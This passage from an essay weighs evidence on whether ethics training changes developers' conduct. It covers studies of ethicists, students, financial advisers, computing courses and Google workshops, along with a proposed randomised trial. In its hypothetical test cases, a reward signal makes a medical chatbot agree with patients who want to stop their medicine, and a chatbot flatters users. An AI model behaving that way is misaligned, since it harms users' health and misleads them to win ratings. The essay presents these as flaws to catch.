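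Regulators depend on insiders too. Companies run most of the tests on their own models, and an inspector who doesn't know which tests a company skipped may not think to ask about them. Laws that protect whistleblowers help only if someone at the company recognises that there is something to report. The EU has also had trouble completing its rules, and it acknowledged in the 2026 regulation that late technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

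Sceptics can accept all this and still put law first. An engineer who foresees misuse will more easily persuade a manager if ignoring the warning could lead to a fine. Knowledge of what a model can do wrong and a legal reason to act on it are more useful together, much as training and rewards may be.

### When a government opposes restraint

Relying on outside rules also assumes that governments want more caution than companies do. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the company wanted tighter limits. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. After negotiations failed, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the military's use of Claude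 and defence contractors' use of it in their work for the Pentagon.

The Pentagon's restrictions rested on two designations with different legal bases, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider continued use of Claude in its systems a national-security risk.

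On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. It also argues that the decision conflicts with the San Francisco ruling.

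In the two-lab example, a government that penalised caution by 2 would increase the advantage of speed from 1 to 3. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how a customer could use a model, not how fast Anthropic developed it, but the incentive is similar because a rival that accepts all lawful uses can take the contracts Anthropic loses.

The Pentagon's side also has a serious argument, similar to the legitimacy objection to ethical engineers. Voters can remove the politicians who oversee the military but not Anthropic's executives, so perhaps a private company shouldn't decide what a lawful military operation may involve. Anthropic's defenders can answer that a supplier is normally free to refuse a sale, and that surveillance law may not yet account for what AI can do. Congress could settle the question by passing a law on military uses of AI. Until it does, Anthropic's limits depend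 on its leaders' willingness to lose business over them.

### Agreements to slow down

Labs might try to stop racing each other by agreeing to be careful, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. If the heads of several labs publicly supported a slowdown in AI development, for example, customers could sue the labs for making an illegal agreement.

Several executives can favour a slowdown without agreeing to one, so the customers might find their claim hard to prove. But the worry behind antitrust law is reasonable. In the two-lab example, an agreement to be careful raises each lab's result from 1 to 3, and an agreement to fix prices can benefit companies in the same way. A court couldn't tell from the labs' profits alone whether they had protected the public or overcharged it. A testing period required by law would avoid much of this difficulty because each lab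 would follow a public rule instead of a private agreement with its rivals.

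## Whether ethics training changes conduct: students, ethicists and financial advisers

Laws and ethics offices work better if people inside a company recognise harm and act on it. Supporters of ethics training believe it produces such people. Few experiments have tested this on programmers, so most of the evidence comes from university students, philosophy professors and financial advisers. Their circumstances are unlike an AI developer's, but researchers could observe their conduct, which is rare in studies of ethics training.

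### What training might change

A course can succeed or fail on four outcomes:

- Knowledge: what people can recall, such as a company's rule against misleading users.
- Reasoning on test cases: how well they analyse a dilemma that somebody else has written down.
- Stated intention: what they say they would do.
- Observed behaviour: what they do when researchers can check it against receipts, official records or other evidence.

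Noticing a moral problem, judging it well, intending to act and acting are separate steps, and success at one need not carry over to the next. A developer may know that the guidelines forbid flattery but fail to notice that a new reward signal encourages it. A test case removes that difficulty because readers already know that something moral is at stake. The developer may reason well about the case and conclude that somebody should delay the launch, but not intend to do it themselves. Even a sincere intention to speak up may weaken when a manager is waiting for an answer.

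People's accounts of their own conduct are a poor substitute for observing it. In one survey, most professors said they answered at least 95% of students' emails. When the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Rust sent professors messages that looked as though undergraduates had written them, only about 60% of the messages got a reply (*The Behavior of Ethicists*, 2014). Some messages may have gone to spam folders, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

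### How professional ethicists behave

If moral philosophy improves conduct, people who teach it for a living should behave better than their colleagues. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, set out several simple views of what philosophical reflection does, each with its own predictions:

| Philosophical reflection | Ethicists' conduct | Match between their opinions and their conduct |
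|---|---|---|
| Reveals what is right and moves people to do it | Better than other professors' | Closer |
| Changes neither opinions nor conduct | The same | The same |
| Reveals what is right but doesn't move people | The same | Possibly looser |
| Produces excuses for what people do anyway | The same or worse | Closer |

These predictions assume that ethicists reflect on moral questions more than other professors do and are otherwise similar to them. If ethics attracts people who behave worse than average to begin with, reflection could improve their conduct without making it better than their colleagues'.

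By 2014 Schwitzgebel, Rust and their collaborators had measured ethicists' conduct in 18 ways, mostly by looking at small everyday duties. Ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other fields all voted an average of 1.1 times a year. At philosophy conferences, 17% of the audience in ethics sessions left cups behind, compared with 18% in other sessions. Participants in ethics sessions were about as likely as others to have paid the conference fee. Among books off the shelf in university libraries, 8.5% of ethics books were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of other philosophy books.

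Schwitzgebel and Rust found no statistically significant difference on 15 of the 18 measures. The two measures of charity gave conflicting results. Ethicists reported giving more than other philosophers, but an offer to donate $10 to charity for each completed survey had no effect on how many ethicists replied. When the researchers averaged 17 of the measures with equal weight, ethicists fell short of the relevant norm 30.1% of the time and other philosophers 31.0%.

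Ethicists did hold stricter opinions. Sixty percent of them thought regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of other philosophers and 45% of professors in other fields. Across all the measures that allowed a comparison, the correlation between opinion and conduct was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for the rest, where 1 would be a perfect match. The differences between these correlations could easily be due to chance.

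These results count against the view that reflection reliably improves conduct. The opinions about meat are consistent with people discovering what is right without changing their behavior, but people who already hold strict opinions may also be more likely to become ethicists.

A single research group produced all these studies, and it chose behavior it could count. The studies did not examine whether ethicists are better at resisting authority, which would matter more in an AI lab than whether they leave cups behind. The results also don't suggest that ethicists reason badly. A lab that hires an ethicist to help write a chatbot's guidelines is paying for knowledge and reasoning, and doesn't need the ethicist to behave better than the engineers.

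### Studies of ethics classes

A first ethics course might affect students more than a career in ethics affects professors, who may have changed most as undergraduates. But in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) found only two studies that directly examined whether university ethics teaching affects conduct.

In one study, 230 business students looked for words in puzzles, threw away their answer sheets and reported their own scores, with small cash prizes for the highest. The researchers then retrieved the sheets from the bin and found that about 16% of the students had claimed more words than they had circled. Those who had taken a required business ethics course were no less likely to do so overall. In the other study, students reported their own scores on a trivia quiz. The course made no difference when the reports were anonymous, but when they weren't,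 students who had taken it exaggerated less. They may have learned what others expected of them without coming to care about it.

Neither study assigned students to the course at random, so those who took it may already have differed from those who did not. Schwitzgebel found such a difference when he re-analysed donation records from the University of Zurich. In their first semester, 82% of philosophy students gave to at least one student charity, compared with 75% of other students. By the eighth semester, the figures were 83% and 73%. Studying philosophy had no detectable effect on how many students gave.

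Far more studies measure what students say or how they reason than how they behave. Schwitzgebel discusses two meta-analyses from 2009, which combine the results of many such studies. Both report an effect size called *d*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. One covered 25 studies of business ethics teaching and found a *d* of 0.29, and the other covered 20 studies of ethics teaching in the sciences and found 0.42.

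On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, those effects would be gains of 2.9 and 4.2 points. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.42 means the average student who took the course outscores about 66% of those who didn't, compared with 50% if the course had no effect.

Schwitzgebel suspects that even these modest figures are too high. Researchers often favour the courses they are testing, students can guess which answers will please their teachers, and journals prefer positive results. In one study of a 20-hour course in Finland, scores rose from 8.9 to 10.0 out of 34, but the control group had only six students.

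Watts and colleagues' newer meta-analysis of ethics teaching in the sciences (2017) can't show whether the teaching improves conduct. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer note in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020) that it left out behaviour, because almost all the studies measured moral reasoning, attitudes or knowledge of standards. One common measure, the Defining Issues Test, presents dilemmas, such as whether to steal an overpriced drug to save a spouse, and asks people how much various considerations matter. People can score well by recognising mature moral arguments, even if they never act on them.

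### Students who bought less meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer wanted to observe conduct directly, and chose the ethics of eating meat as their topic. Philosophers who write about factory farming mostly agree that it is better to eat less factory-farmed meat, so a good class should lead students to eat less of it, and receipts show what they buy. Cokelet and Singer, who had both taught the subject, expected students to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change.

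The experiment took place in 2017 at the University of California, Riverside, with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. About half the discussion groups read an article against eating factory-farmed meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and received a link to an optional 11-minute film. The other groups did the same with material on charitable giving. The researchers later matched 13,642 campus food purchases to 495 of the students. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99, because cheaper ones were often snacks and drinks.

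| Share of purchases of $4.99 or more that contained meat | Before the class | After the class |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that discussed meat | 51.6% | 45.3% |
| Groups that discussed charity | 51.6% | 51.9% |

The share fell by 6.3 percentage points in the meat groups and rose by 0.3 in the charity groups, a difference of 6.6 points, or roughly one meat purchase in eight. Among the students with enough receipts to judge, the researchers found only one who appeared to have turned vegetarian, so the fall came mostly from many people buying a little less meat. The effect did not appear to fade in the data, and the researchers estimate that it lasted at least several weeks.

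Opinions changed too. In the meat groups, 43% of students agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity groups. But the correlation between students' agreement and the share of meat in their later purchases was only −0.13, which means that agreement accounted for less than 2% of the variation in purchases. Students' stated plans to avoid such meat were slightly more strongly correlated with their purchases, at −0.22, and accounted for about 5% of the variation. The researchers had few receipts for many students, which would weaken any correlation. Still, asking students what they believe or intend after a course is evidently a poor way to find out whether it changed their conduct.

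The researchers also sent students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant. The same share of voucher users in each group, 10%, bought a vegetarian or vegan meal, but only 373 students used their vouchers, too few to rule out a modest effect. The charity groups were less inclined than the meat groups to say they would avoid spending large amounts on luxuries, so they may have reacted against their lesson.

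Philosophical argument may also have had little to do with the fall in meat purchases. Every teaching assistant who led a discussion about meat was a vegetarian, and more than half the students in those groups said they had watched at least part of the film. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021) describe a 2019 follow-up in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*. Teaching assistants with various diets led discussions of the same article, and about half the groups watched the film first.

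In the groups that saw the film, the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51% to 37%. It fell less in the other groups and stayed about the same among students who weren't taking the courses. The researchers had receipts for only 113 students in the classes, so the size of the film's effect is uncertain. If the effect is real, a course for developers might achieve more by including recordings of people a product has hurt than by relying on argument alone.

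The pandemic prevented the researchers from following students for a year, but a similar experiment suggests that the effect might have faded. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a study of 215 students in economics classes at Occidental College. Half the classes spent about 55 minutes on the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. The share of meat in those students' purchases fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year.

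Eating less meat is also easier than changing an AI product. A student can do it alone at the next lunch, often without paying more. A developer who wants to stop a chatbot from flattering people has to persuade colleagues, and may get a worse performance review for trying. Thoughtful people also disagree on many questions about AI, so a course could change developers' choices in opposite directions and show no average effect.

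The follow-up cites research finding that people are more likely to use what they learned when they can easily see how it relates to their situation. This is a reason to teach developers about decisions they will soon make, such as how to weight reward signals, rather than teach them a theory and leave them to work out how to apply it.

### The exam for investment advisers

The best evidence from working professionals comes from American finance. Representatives who want to become investment advisers have to pass an exam, and one version, the Series 66, tests technical knowledge as well as rules and ethics. Rules and ethics made up 80% of it until 2010, when their share fell to 50% to make room for more technical questions.

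Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, compared financial advisers who had passed an older exam, which had more on rules and ethics, with those who had passed a newer version. Their data covered nearly 1.2 million representatives and advisers between 2007 and 2017. They compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year, and accounted for differences in experience and qualifications. Those who had passed the older exam were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct.

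Sutherland (2020) writes in *Study finds ethics can be taught*, a summary of the research, that the difference applies to any given year after the exam. As a hypothetical example, if 8 in every 1,000 advisers who passed the newer exam committed misconduct in a year, 6 in every 1,000 who passed the older one would. The offences range from failing to tell customers about a risk to forging signatures and stealing. About 8% of people in these jobs have some misconduct on their records.

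The researchers conclude that the exam affected what advisers considered acceptable as well as which rules they knew. Better knowledge of the rules could explain why advisers who had studied them more thoroughly broke fewer by accident, but MIT Sloan's *Can ethics be taught?* (2019) reports a similar pattern for fraud, theft and deception, and few advisers would need to study for an exam to know that theft is forbidden.

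The effect was strongest among the least experienced advisers. It was weak or absent among advisers with misconduct on their records and those at firms where misconduct was common. Sutherland suggests that the exam works by priming, meaning that early exposure to rules and ethics prepares people to behave well later. For an AI lab, this would favour training new graduates before they pick up bad habits from colleagues. The findings also suggest that a course will have the least effect in teams where misconduct is already common.

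The researchers could not assign exams at random, and people who qualified before 2010 may differ from later entrants in ways the comparison did not account for. Official records also include only misconduct that somebody noticed, and advisers who know the rules well may be better at hiding it. But the study followed a very large number of people in their jobs, many of them for years, which makes it much stronger evidence than a test at the end of a course.

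### Teaching rules and teaching philosophy

People studying for the exam learned something rather different from the philosophy that Harland or the Oxford seminar would teach. NASAA, the association of state securities regulators, designs the exam, and its *Uniform Combined State Law Examination (Series 66) Exam Specifications and Outline* (2011) lists what the exam has covered since 2010. Of the 50 questions on rules and ethics, 30 deal with securities law and 20 with ethical practices and fiduciary obligations (an adviser's duties to put clients' interests first). The ethics topics include disclosing fees, looking after clients' money, excessive trading and insider trading, but the outline contains no moral or political philosophy.

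The study is therefore more direct evidence for teaching people the specific duties of their job than for teaching them philosophy. Candidates for the exam learn not to trade excessively in a client's account to earn commission, but they don't have to explain why this is wrong, or say what an adviser should do when two clients' interests conflict and no rule applies.

AI developers have fewer settled duties to learn than financial advisers do, but a course could still cover the uses of AI that the law prohibits, the company's guidelines for its models, and whom to tell about a problem. It would help less in deciding how much praise from a chatbot is too much, or whether a vague worry justifies delaying a launch. Philosophy may help with these questions and with deciding what the rules should be, but the evidence from finance doesn't test whether it does.

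Advisers also had strong reasons to take the material seriously, because they had to pass the exam to qualify and regulators could punish them for breaking the rules it covered. Both versions of the exam came with these incentives, so the incentives can't explain the difference between the two groups of advisers, but they may explain why the content mattered at all. An engineer who clicks through the same material in an online module, with no regulator and no consequences for failing a test, might forget it within a week.

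### Leaving an employer and changing it

Advisers who had passed the older exam were also more likely to leave employers in trouble. After news broke in 2016 that Wells Fargo had opened millions of fake accounts to meet sales targets, they were the most likely of the bank's advisers to leave. They were also 6.5% more likely to leave firms before major scandals became public, according to Walsh in *Can ethics be taught?*. A scandal was more likely at a firm in the year after such advisers left, perhaps because staff often see early signs such as aggressive selling or a failure to discipline offenders.

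An AI lab's board could treat the resignations of conscientious staff as a similar warning. But these departures also show how training can improve individuals' conduct without improving the company's. When conscientious people leave, objections become less likely, and the people who stay may be more willing to tolerate misconduct.

Training can sometimes change a workplace as well. In *Is Formal Ethics Training Merely Cosmetic?* (2014), Warren, Gaspar and Laufer studied bank employees before and after their employer introduced formal ethics training. Two years after a single session, employees reported seeing less unethical behaviour and expressed stronger intentions to behave ethically. At first they also rated the bank's stated values as more important, but that change didn't last, so the other improvements probably didn't depend on it.

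A survey that compares many companies at one time can make ethics training appear to worsen conduct, because companies with a recent scandal may be the most likely to introduce it. Following the same workplace over time avoids that mistake, although other changes at the bank could have contributed to the improvement. Employees' reports about their colleagues are also weaker evidence than official records, because people who have just attended a course may describe their workplace more favourably, or notice misconduct they would previously have overlooked.

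## Whether ethics training changes what software and AI developers do

Studies of students and financial advisers provide only indirect evidence about people who build software. Researchers have also studied developers and computing students directly, but they have mostly asked them what they think or would do, and have seldom observed what they do at work.

### Reading a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, says its code of ethics should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it does. They recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience, and asked each to imagine joining a company as its lead developer. They told 90 participants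 that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the other 78 that it was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text.

Everyone then read 11 short scenarios and, for each, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers based most of the scenarios on dilemmas that programmers had posted on the website Stack Exchange, and adapted the rest from an earlier study of business students. The topics included reporting problems, collecting users' data, intellectual property, code quality and honesty with customers. In one scenario, a developer who needs more time can either copy company data to a personal hard drive and work at home, or stay late at the office. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics chose to copy the data, as did 6 of the 56 who had not.

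The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. Excluding students who had barely looked at it didn't change the result.

Another scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's software made diesel cars pollute less whenever it detected an official test. After the scenarios, participants could name any news stories they had recognised. None of the 19 students who mentioned Volkswagen had been willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students. A gap that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may make better decisions if they see how their choices resemble a notorious case.

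That is a sensible idea for a course, but the evidence for it is thin. The study did not randomly assign students to learn about the Volkswagen case, and students who follow the news may be more cautious anyway. Of the 105 professionals, 42 were willing to write the software and only one mentioned the case, although it had cost Volkswagen about $30 billion and most of them had probably heard of it. The question may therefore have identified people who bothered to write an answer rather than people who knew about the case.

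Showing people a code is also a weak test of ethics training. A course gives people time to discuss cases, practise and make mistakes, whereas these participants read a page or two and started answering. The comparison group had just read that their imaginary employer had strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed reminder with a vague one. The researchers also preferred scenarios on which people in a pilot study had disagreed. Such cases are often hard because two accepted principles conflict, and a code that requires both honesty and confidentiality doesn't settle which matters more. And because each scenario spelled out the dilemma, the experiment couldn't show whether a code helps people notice one. The result should worry a lab whose only ethics training is emailing its staff a code, but it is little evidence about the effects of an eight-week seminar.

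### Ethics modules in computing courses

Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme brings philosophers into ordinary computer science courses to teach short sessions on ethical questions related to the technical material. Students can therefore study ethics several times before they graduate without taking a separate course. According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), the programme has helped Stanford, the University of Toronto, the Technion in Israel and the University of Nebraska–Lincoln start responsible computing programmes. The philosopher Matthew Kopec told the Gazette that since ChatGPT "everybody is now convinced that we need to rush" to teach students ethical reasoning.

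Kopec had earlier warned that such modules were more popular than the evidence for them justified. Toronto and Northeastern University in Boston have both tried to produce more evidence.

In 2021, Diane Horton and her colleagues at Toronto added two modules on contact tracing during the pandemic to a programming course. Students argued for the view of an assigned stakeholder, such as a health professional or someone who cared most about privacy. Somerset summarises the results in *Notes on : ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’*. The researchers scored students out of 42 using six questions about their interest in ethical issues and their confidence in dealing with them. The average rose from 28.1 to 32.4 among 217 students who took the modules, and from 27.9 to 28.2 among 624 students in a different programming course without modules.

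The final gap is about 0.6 standard deviations, larger than the average effects in the two meta-analyses of ethics teaching from 2009. But the students rated their own confidence in handling ethical issues, which is different from skill. They also weren't randomly assigned to the courses, and the groups differed in other ways. Women made up 24% of the students who took the modules and 38% of the comparison group.

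Horton's team later studied whether the modules had any effect outside the classroom. According to the abstract of their 2024 paper, on the University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations* page, they surveyed students who had gone on to work placements in industry or research. They asked whether the students recognised ethical issues at work and whether the modules had helped them deal with these. When the team won a teaching award, the University of Toronto quoted Horton as saying that students were "better able to identify ethical issues arising in their work". The team was more cautious in the abstract, writing that the results suggest a positive effect and need further assessment. This is the right question to ask, but students may be wrong about whether a module helped them at work, and their placement employers might disagree with them.

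A 2023 study by the same team suggests that more modules aren't necessarily better. A modest number, spread over a degree, may be enough to keep students' attitudes and confidence high. If the same is true of behavior, a lab could run occasional short sessions instead of a long course.

Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, evaluated Northeastern's modules in autumn 2021. The modules took up no more than two class periods. In an AI course, students judged which people a driverless car should endanger, worked out whose interests its design affected, and traced bias in tools such as facial recognition. In a machine learning course, they tried to design a fair hiring procedure in an online game. The researchers compared the answers of 189 students before and after the modules, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree)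 to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement (shortened) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 |
| Any design choice that the law permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Designers need the work of experts from several disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 |
| Before enrolling, I was sure I wanted to major in computing | 3.63 | 3.71 |

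The last statement served as a check, because a module can't change how sure somebody was before starting university. Agreement with it still rose by 0.08, the same amount as agreement that designers should consider the moral implications of each choice. Only the changes on values in design and on the law remained statistically significant when the researchers compared them with the check. Many students already held the desired views, which left little room for improvement. On moral implications, 64% had chosen the most favourable answer before the module began.

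Students also said afterwards that the modules had made them better at noticing ethical implications (4.13 on average) and more motivated to address them (4.03). They didn't agree that the modules had improved their programming (2.58), so they weren't just praising everything. But the study had no comparison group, and students may have given the answers their teachers hoped for.

In an older study, *Ethics Test Results Before and After Ethics Training*, Berry and Berenbach (2010) tested students at the start and end of a course on computers and society. Learning ethics had no effect on their scores, though in some ways they became slightly more "expedient" (readier to choose convenience over principle). For one item, students had to say whether they would be more likely to choose an ethical solution than an expedient one. A student who has learned how hard that can be may give a lower and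 more honest answer, so a falling score need not mean worse conduct. The same problem makes rising scores in other studies hard to interpret.

### Foreseeing harm without a prompt

A study of a technology ethics course at Princeton tried to measure whether students notice an ethical problem that nobody has pointed out, and what they would do about it.

The course covered several moral theories, past harms from technology and why whistleblowers struggle to be heard. Students also role-played product development, making decisions with little information. Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework*, surveyed 67 of the course's students at the end of term, along with 315 other undergraduates with similar majors and interests. Each student imagined developing four products, such as facial recognition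 software. The first two product descriptions didn't mention ethical concerns, while the last two spelled them out. The students first said how they would reach a decision and what they would take into account. The researchers asked only later whether the situation raised moral issues.

Students from the ethics course rated the moral stakes higher, averaging 5.77 out of 7 against 5.20 for the others. They were also more likely to mention issues such as fairness or bias when describing in their own words what a developer should consider. But the researchers report no significant difference in moral awareness for the products whose problems nobody had pointed out, where a difference would have shown better foresight. They suggest that the sample may have been too small, or that one course isn't enough for students with little work experience.

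The differences in what students planned to do were modest but consistent:

| Average rating out of 7 | Ethics course | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Would look for more information before deciding | 6.13 | 5.72 |
| Would seek people with different perspectives | 5.92 | 5.51 |
| Would consider society's goals | 5.72 | 5.36 |
| Would consider the organisation's goals | 4.74 | 5.13 |

Students chose to take the ethics course, so they may have cared more about society's goals before it began. The researchers had planned to compare answers from the start and end of term, but only 33 of the course's students completed both surveys. Among students with earlier data, the two groups looked broadly alike, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it.

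The course also seems to have made students gloomier about the industry. They believed more strongly than other students that developers put their own careers first. That belief could prepare them for pressure at work or persuade them that resisting it is pointless. Foster-Hanson and colleagues ask whether students will keep to their stated priorities once they are "employees with bills to pay", which a survey of undergraduates can't show.

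### Google's moral imagination workshops

Between 2019 and 2025, Google staff ran more than 70 ethics workshops for about 1,000 people from product and research teams. A workshop usually lasted one or two days. The method is named after moral imagination, the ability to notice that one's view of a decision is limited and to imagine other ways of seeing it.

Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2023), in *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination*, describe four steps, which follow a preparatory meeting to learn about the team's project:

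1. Reflection. Team members say what motivates their work, what the world would look like if their product succeeded, and which values matter most. They then look for places where their current plans don't match those values.
2. Expansion. The facilitators present a story about the team's own technology 5 or 10 years in the future, which ends on a cliffhanger. Participants play different people the technology affects and argue against one another. They also imagine harms and consider whose views the team has left out.
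3. Evaluation. The facilitators introduce moral theories as different ways to approach a problem. The team practises weighing values that conflict and tries to agree on how to resolve a particular case.
4. Action. The team writes "responsibility objectives", specific commitments that it can add to its product requirements or quarterly goals.

For example, a team building a companion chatbot might start by saying it wants to relieve loneliness. In the story, a widower in 2035 talks to the chatbot all day and no longer answers his daughter's calls. One engineer plays the daughter, another plays the widower, who says he has never been happier, and a third plays an investor. The team might then have to decide whether the chatbot should encourage him to call her, and commit to measuring how users' contact with other people changes over six months. As this invented example shows, the method suits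 developers better than a general lecture because they end up with a task on a list they already use.

*Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) uses facilitators' notes, observations and interviews to explain why some workshops went badly. Participants who had taken a college philosophy course or earlier corporate ethics training sometimes doubted that philosophical theory was relevant to their work. The facilitators learned to avoid words like "deontology" and to spend less time on the history of ideas. Some senior engineers found role-play silly, though one willing participant was usually enough to get the others started. Participants also passed responsibility to others, with remarks such as "legal would need to weigh in".

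Rank also affected who spoke up. In one workshop, a senior manager presented the project's ethical considerations as reasons for decisions he had already made, and junior staff kept quiet. The facilitators asked everyone to write down their answers before speaking and invited junior members by name to contribute. By the afternoon, junior engineers were raising concerns that challenged the manager's account. In another workshop, a team called the exercises a "rigid checklist", so the facilitators dropped the agenda and asked what was worrying people. The team then discussed a conflict it had been avoiding, between fairness and expanding its system.

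These are changes in what people said in workshops with a trained facilitator. Lange and colleagues have less evidence about what happened afterwards. Teams that wrote objectives into their planning documents showed signs of continued attention to them in later project discussions, but those teams may already have meant to act on them. Workshops that ended in general discussion usually had little visible effect later. One team had to shelve its objectives when the company reorganised, although other teams remained interested in a presentation and an internal website it had made. Teams under deadline pressure sometimes postponed their workshop, although it might have mattered most at that point.

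The programme's staff didn't compare teams that attended with similar teams that didn't. They collected no systematic data on whether teams met their objectives or changed their products. Every team volunteered, and the people assessing the workshops had mostly designed or run them. In 2023 the staff said they were studying the method's efficacy separately, but the 2026 paper says they have done no formal evaluation of outcomes and calls its findings hypotheses. It still describes winning developers' trust in this way as necessary for responsible innovation, which is more than the evidence can support. A law or a manager might also stop a harmful product, whether or not the team trusted the facilitators.

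### A trial that could settle the question

Controlled experiments are rare in research on responsible AI in industry, but one large trial could show whether training changes developers' decisions. Random assignment is practical for a short lesson. For example, *Ethics vs. Abstraction* (2024) describes a lab study that randomly assigned 85 students to learn a data-sorting method with or without ethics and tested how well they spotted ethical issues. A trial at AI labs would have to be much larger and track what participants do at work after the training.

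Researchers could randomly choose half of a large set of teams to take the ethics course. The other teams would take a technical course of the same length, so that both groups got equal time away from work and equal attention. Assigning whole teams is better than splitting them, because trained engineers would probably talk to untrained teammates about the course, making the two groups harder to compare. Assigning whole teams also suits training designed for teams, such as Google's.

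Some weeks later, each developer would review a realistic plan with a hidden flaw. For example, a coding agent might propose a new reward signal that raises users' ratings of a medical chatbot, but test results in an appendix show that the chatbot now agrees with patients who want to stop taking their medicine. Researchers would measure whether the developer raises the problem in writing before approving the plan. Experts who don't know who took which course would judge whether each concern is justified. Researchers would tell staff in advance that some tasks during the year would be tests, without saying which, and would catch the flaw before it could reach users.

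Suppose 30% of developers without ethics training raise a justified concern, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 40%. If they test at the 5% level, they have a 5% chance of finding a difference when the training does nothing. With 80% power, they have an 80% chance of finding a difference if training does raise the share to 40%.

Random variation makes the observed difference wobble around the true one, and its standard error measures by how much. At the 5% level, researchers count a difference as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that mark, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in all. With *n* people in each group, the standard error is

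√[(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / *n*] = √(0.45 / *n*)

The expected difference of 0.1 must therefore equal 2.8 × √(0.45 / *n*). Solving for *n* gives 2.8² × 0.45 / 0.1² = 353. A slightly more exact formula gives 356, so the trial needs about 355 people in each group.

That would be enough if everyone decided independently, but teammates share a manager, a deadline and habits, so eight people from one team provide less information than eight from different teams. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the size of a team and *r* is the correlation between teammates' outcomes. The correlation is 0 if teammates are no more alike than strangers, and 1 if they all do the same thing, in which case a team of eight counts as one person. With teams of eight and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7. The trial then needs about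 355 × 1.7, or roughly 600 people (about 75 teams), in each group.

A total of 1,200 developers is more than a fifth of Anthropic's staff, so several companies might have to take part. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 30% to 35%, would require many more people, about 1,375 per group even before the adjustment for teams. By the same arithmetic, the experiment on the ACM code, with groups of 90 and 78, could reliably detect only a very large change, such as a rise from 30% to 51%. Its null result is therefore stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a smaller one that would still be useful.

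Google's programme shows that numbers like these are realistic. If it had randomly chosen which volunteer teams attended immediately and which waited six months, its 1,000 participants would have formed two groups of about 500, and every team would still have had its workshop. The result would have applied only to volunteers, but it would have been far better evidence than facilitators' notes.

Researchers should use observed decisions as the main outcome, because trained developers may score better on a questionnaire, or give a better account of their own conduct, and still approve the same plans.

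Researchers should also include some test plans with no flaw, because otherwise a course that teaches people to object to everything would look like a success. They should repeat the tests after six months to see whether the effect lasts. They should also record what managers did about each concern, since trained developers might raise more concerns without changing the product that launches.

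## Whether the main obstacle is knowledge or the organisation

Training developers to raise concerns achieves little if their managers ignore those concerns, but even managers who want to listen need someone on the team to recognise a problem. The choice between training and new rewards therefore depends partly on whether the bigger obstacle is developers' lack of knowledge or their company's priorities.

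The largest collection of evidence on this question is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, in which Wesley Deng and eight colleagues reviewed 161 studies. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept only peer-reviewed studies that had gathered evidence from people working in industry. The earliest dates from 2019 and the latest from August 2025, and 49 appeared in 2024 alone. Some used more than one method:

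| Method | Studies | Average number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 |
| Questioning people as they work | 3 | Not reported |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | Not reported |

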